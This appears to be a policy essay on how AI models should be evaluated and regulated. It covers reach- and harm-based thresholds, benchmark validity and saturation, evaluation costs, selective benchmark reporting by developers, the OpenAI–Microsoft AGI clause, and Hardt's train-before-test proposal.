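*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how a rule based on reach could work. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not, because otherwise almost every internet user would count.

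Companies that offer access to models would report their user numbers every month, and the regulator would add them up for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting requirement to start at thousands of users and cover hundreds of companies. A model's total number of users would matter to its legal status only at a much higher level, perhaps millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing the exact thresholds, because little is publicly known about how many people use each model.

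The EU AI Act already provides some basis for this approach. When the European Commission considers whether to place a model in the strictest category, it must consider the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Reach matters most for harms that do not require an especially capable model. If a chatbot used by millions of people slightly favours one political party, it may barely influence each user but could still have a significant effect on an election. Röttger and colleagues believe such harms are almost certainly happening already, though they don't think reach alone could cause a catastrophe.

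Suppose D has 30 million users and none of the other four has more than 100,000. A threshold of a million users would catch only D, which the capability scores suggest is harmless. That would be a mistake if the regulator aimed to prevent attacks, but not if D gave its users misleading information about vaccines. E might have only a dozen users, all in one criminal gang. Röttger and colleagues would not count people who run a model privately, so the figures might never include the gang.

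Counting users has practical problems too. If another company builds its own app on a model, the model's supplier may see only one customer even if the app has a million users. The proposal would therefore require the app's operator to report as well, although some users would then be counted twice. Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that a reach rule would burden more companies, could become politically contentious because it concerns bias, and would require regulators with a wider range of expertise.

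#### Estimating harm

A rule could instead apply when the expected harm from a model exceeds a limit. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

- N is the number of attempts in a year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average harm from a successful attempt.

The harm due to an AI model is the difference between the total damage with and without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from hospitals, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

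The method then adjusts for how a company releases the model. If limiting access to approved customers reduced the additional harm to a tenth of what it would be with public access, the figure would fall to $2.5 million. Letting anyone download the model could raise it above $25 million, because users could remove its safeguards. A version of B that only security firms can use may be much less dangerous than one that anyone can download, although both score 95.

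Regulators ultimately care about expected harm, but estimates of it are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. For the effects of AI, they use illustrative values that they hope experts and better data will replace. A developer could easily dispute such an estimate in court. The regulator would also still have to measure hacking ability to calculate P, although it would not need a general score.

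### Combining the rules

Regulators can combine these options, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that a threshold based on both computation and test results might improve on either alone. The number of models a combined rule covers depends on whether a model has to meet one condition or both. In the example, a rule for models with an average of 60 *or* a score of 80 in any domain would apply to all five models, while a rule that required both would apply to none.

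Vanschoren recommends a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with tests for harmful behaviour, but his proposal is unclear about whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. He wants safety tests to identify dangerous models regardless of their general ability, which implies that either condition should be enough. Yet his tiered procedure would exempt most models with low general scores from the main safety tests, so in practice a model would usually have to meet both. A law would need to state which rule applies, because E's developer would have duties only if one condition is enough.

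## What stands in the way of changing evaluation practice?

A regulator who wanted separate thresholds for hacking, biology and persuasion would need sound tests of each, and the money, staff and access to run them. Developers, investors and governments also have reasons to prefer one headline figure. Several of these obstacles weaken single scores too, because a composite index combines the same tests.

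### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
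| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

The standard for evidence was loose enough that a paper could meet it by taking its tasks from real programming work or by suggesting that its design reflected what users want. Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

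The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

These weaknesses affect an index as much as its components. Averaging can cancel out errors specific to one benchmark, but not those that many share, such as questions that leaked into training data. But separate scores need more evidence. The publisher of an index can defend it as an average over nine named tests, whereas a score labelled "reasoning" implies that the test measures reasoning more than reading or general progress.

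*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the psychologists' check on such labels to 56 AI benchmarks, comparing correlations within and between abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, as does the international guidance that built on NIST's draft. If a reasoning test requires specialist knowledge, for instance, evaluators should first find out whether the model has that knowledge. This recommendation would affect the 61% of benchmarks that treat their subject as a combination of abilities. ADeLe has exposed mislabelled benchmarks, which is the best evidence that better labels are possible.

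### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Valid benchmarks can still saturate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its apparent ceiling and too close together to tell apart reliably. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They found 29 highly saturated by this measure.

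Benchmarks often saturate early. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the researchers analysed several properties together, age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

The total of 29, about half of the 60 benchmarks, is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on one assumption. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of each benchmark's number of questions, so a test with 900 questions is treated as if it had 30. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 87%. The saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, is then 0.88, which counts as high. With all 900 questions, it would be 0.02, which counts as low. Using the full number of questions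 for all 60 benchmarks hardly changed their order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Most of the others moved by one category.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates and rules for retiring benchmarks. Larger tests were less saturated, although this partly follows from the saturation formula, which assumes less uncertainty when there are more questions. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

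A single index handles saturation better in one respect, because item response theory can link an old test to its replacement. But once the tests in a subject are saturated, that subject stops affecting the ranking, and the index hides this. Mathematics made up a fifth of CAISI's overall score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet the three mathematics tests barely separated that model from GPT-5.5. Separate scores at least let readers see which tests no longer distinguish between models.

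Testers could also borrow standards from professions that already judge difficult work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as human ones. It suggests trying the same with law review articles, conference papers and short-story competitions.

### Money, people and access

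Computation can be a small part of the cost of an evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts to take over AISI's hardest simulated network probably cost around $2,000 in total, not counting the work of designing the network, setting up the model and checking what it did.

Staff may be harder to find than money. Even if every benchmark stayed within the limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, an agency that ran six benchmarks on 100 models a year would spend up to $600,000 and need about eight full-time staff. Adding three more for each of four dangers would triple that to $1.8 million and about 25 people. A large government can afford this, but it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Thorough tests for biological weapons or loss of control would also take much longer than the suggested limits allow.

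Human baselines add to the expense because experts' time is costly and each new ability needs its own comparison group. Even the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-dimension model, which included nine tiers of people, had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings. Each additional test can also reduce the number of models evaluators can compare. Zhu had complete results for 96 configurations on twelve text benchmarks, and requiring one more benchmark that included pictures would have cut that number to at most 66.

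Evaluators could save money by running some tests and predicting the results of the rest. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) compares methods for doing this. These methods can fail badly on an unusual model, which is the kind a regulator most needs to find. In one trial, a model scored 15 standard deviations above the average on a task for which only two of the comparison models had results. The typical error of one standard method rose to 1.41 for that group of models, compared with 0.72 for a newer method.

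Access to models is a separate problem. To measure the full extent of a dangerous ability, evaluators need the model before its release, with its safeguards switched off. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models. In the United States, Congress has not passed any of the three major bills on frontier AI, so government testers depend largely on developers' cooperation.

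Most of these costs come from testing rather than from reporting several results. Artificial Analysis has to run nine benchmarks whether it publishes one number or nine, so publishing all nine results costs it almost nothing extra. A single score is much cheaper only if it requires fewer tests, or none, as with a compute threshold. Combining a cheap general screen with short tests for particular dangers would save some money, and governments can share the work, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3.

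### Launch tables and leaderboards

Companies have little reason to publish results that make their models look bad. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements, so buyers often couldn't compare two models on the same test.

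Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to evaluate programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If developers could choose the labels in a compulsory capability profile, the same result could count as evidence of different abilities.

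Known errors in a benchmark don't seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report. The benchmark was only a few months old in July, so its popularity might have grown faster without the criticism, but it clearly did not disappear. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes Stanford researchers' search for such problems across thousands of benchmarks, about 5% of which could have serious flaws.

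These launch tables resemble capability profiles in which the seller chose the dimensions. Having an independent body choose the tests would fix this, as it would for an index.

A single rank creates its own problems because publicity and money depend on it. LM Arena ranks chatbots by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised the rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. Nick Heiner said in a conference talk that people had also bet millions of dollars on LM Arena results in prediction markets (AI Engineer, 2026). Testers can reduce the problem by insisting that companies submit exactly the version they release, but people will still have reasons to manipulate a public rank.

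### National rankings and the search for AGI

A single figure, such as a lag of eight months, is easy for a minister to repeat and for a newspaper to print. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks have become geopolitically important and that technology executives recite their companies' scores to shareholders. If a national government published only a list of strengths and weaknesses, journalists would probably turn it into a ranking.

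An evaluation can report several figures and still meet the demand for a simple answer. Economic reports give both growth and unemployment, and CAISI has already published a separate lag for hacking. The dispute over its DeepSeek evaluation also suggests that a single figure does not end the argument, since critics go on to question the tests behind it.

Some contracts and company missions refer to a single point on the scale, called AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to count the work or how far ahead the systems must be. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology nevertheless depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the terms:

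- In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.
- According to documents reported in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
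- In April 2026, they replaced the terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates.

Under the current agreement, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states this directly.

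This history is a reason not to use a single point of general intelligence as a trigger. The $100 billion test was precise, but it measured commercial success, so a modest model with good marketing might pass and a brilliant one that was expensive to run might fail. The expert panel would have had to interpret a vague definition with a great deal of money at stake. Fixed dates avoided the problem because the contract no longer depended on capability.

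Other agreements may still contain similar terms. Amazon has agreed to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI if certain conditions are met, but GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that the public filing does not disclose the milestone. The suggestion that the milestone refers to AGI is speculation.

The idea also shapes benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that the creators of two popular ones, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, wanted to measure progress towards "Expert AGI", meaning performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition doesn't specify which adults or which tasks. Baack and colleagues argue that interest in this goal has distracted benchmark designers from checking construct validity.

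### Who decides which dimensions count?

For now, the people who write benchmarks and the companies that advertise the results largely decide which abilities matter. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry, 39.0% at universities and 0.4% in government. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. Developers reported their models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves.

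Industry researchers often know best what new models can do, so their involvement isn't a problem in itself. But their choices reflect their interests. Mathematics was the most common subject among the 15 most popular benchmarks, and none of the 231 benchmarks in the study dealt with bias or safety. Companies usually report safety tests in more technical documents, which the study did not cover.

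Experts from outside industry might not agree on a better list. Participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on a definition of "reasoning". They also discussed the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. According to Stanford HAI, some of the organisers have started an "AI Construct Lexis", a shared reference work on AI traits and terms modelled on one that cognitive scientists use. It could make disagreements clearer, but it would not determine which traits deserve a regulator's attention.

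Formal standards bodies need broad agreement. An ISO draft normally passes only if at least two thirds of the participating national members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This rule protects smaller countries and gives the result legitimacy, but it also favours wording that few members will oppose. Companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, while most charities and university departments cannot. Large developers therefore have more influence than you would expect from a system of national votes.

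The process is also slow compared with AI development. The European standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules are still overdue, although the Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. Of the benchmarks that developers featured in 2025, 71.9% had appeared within the previous three years, so a standard that named particular tests could easily be out of date by the time it was published.

A single score would not avoid these disputes, and might make them worse. Committee members can settle a disagreement over a list by including everyone's preferred property, but the weights in an index have to add up to 100%, so giving one property more weight means giving others less. Standards bodies could reduce delays by agreeing only on definitions and procedures and letting a public testing body update the benchmarks. Euro NCAP already revises its crash tests without waiting for an international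 standard.

### The history of IQ testing

Some of the anger over IQ tests carries over into arguments about a single scale for AI. The French psychologist Alfred Binet helped create the first widely used intelligence test in 1905 to identify children who needed extra support at school, and he warned against treating the result as a fixed quantity. In the United States, supporters of eugenics soon used mental tests to argue that some people should not have children. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation law in 1927, in the case of Carrie Buck, whom officials had classified as "feeble-minded". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century.

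Disputes over the fairness of IQ tests have led many people to associate a single number for intelligence with a claim that some groups are naturally inferior. In 1979, for example, a federal judge in California barred the state from using IQ tests to place Black children in special classes, after finding that the tests were racially biased.

The finding that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others never justified the abuses, but the abuses don't refute it either. Neither settles how to evaluate AI. Ranking two chatbots does not deny anyone an education or a family. But when evaluators compare AI with "human level", they again have to decide which people to test and whether the questions favour some of them. They face the same difficulty if they report separate scores.

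More modest names might help. "Epoch Capabilities Index" is less likely to be confused with IQ than "Intelligence Index", and a name that listed the tasks would be even less so. It is unclear whether such names would reduce the disagreement, but they would keep a summary of benchmark scores from sounding like a theory of the mind.

### Moritz Hardt's case for repair

Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarking, agrees with most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks researchers can make them work. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His main argument is that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when the scores are unreliable.

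The evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers built a new test set in 2019 for ImageNet, the benchmark that drove much of the field's progress during the 2010s. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Hardt's essay describes a more demanding test called ImageNot, which researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping it the same size. When they trained the main models from scratch on the new images, the ranking was again the same.

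Language models are harder to rank because they are trained on different collections of text, some of which contain far more material resembling a particular test. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student who did not prepare and a worse one who did. He proposes train-before-test, which gives every model the same further training for a task before testing it.

Zhang, Hardt and a colleague tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, as Zhang (2026) describes in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if two benchmarks order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

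| Measure | Ordinary testing | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First component's share of the variance | 70% | 86% |

In terms of pairs, average agreement rose from about 76% to 88%. The last row gives some support to a single scale, because it suggests that uneven preparation causes part of the apparent variety in models' abilities. But train-before-test measures how well a model can learn a task. As Zhang says, ordinary testing is still the better guide for someone who wants to use a model immediately. A clinic choosing software this month should care how well each model is already prepared, because it will use the model as it is. A regulator deciding whether to let anyone download a model may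 care more about what the model could learn, because criminals could train it further.

The method also adds work to evaluation, since testers have to train every model for every benchmark. They usually can't do this with a closed model unless its developer helps. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer version that needs only one training example and then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This version brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together but still requires training.

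A regulator could not set a threshold from a reliable ranking of models alone. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to find which of two models is better, and using it as a certificate that a model is good enough. Koyejo adds that a company can try a system on a small scale before relying on it, while a regulator often needs the evidence in advance. Such certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but not for general-purpose AI.

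Hardt also writes in his essay that people are running out of ways to grade models that know more than they do, a problem he does not claim to have solved. AI models can act as judges, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a sample of answers graded by people. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the human-graded sample would. Testers would still need either experts to grade many answers or tasks whose results a computer can check, such as formal proofs and attacks on simulated networks.
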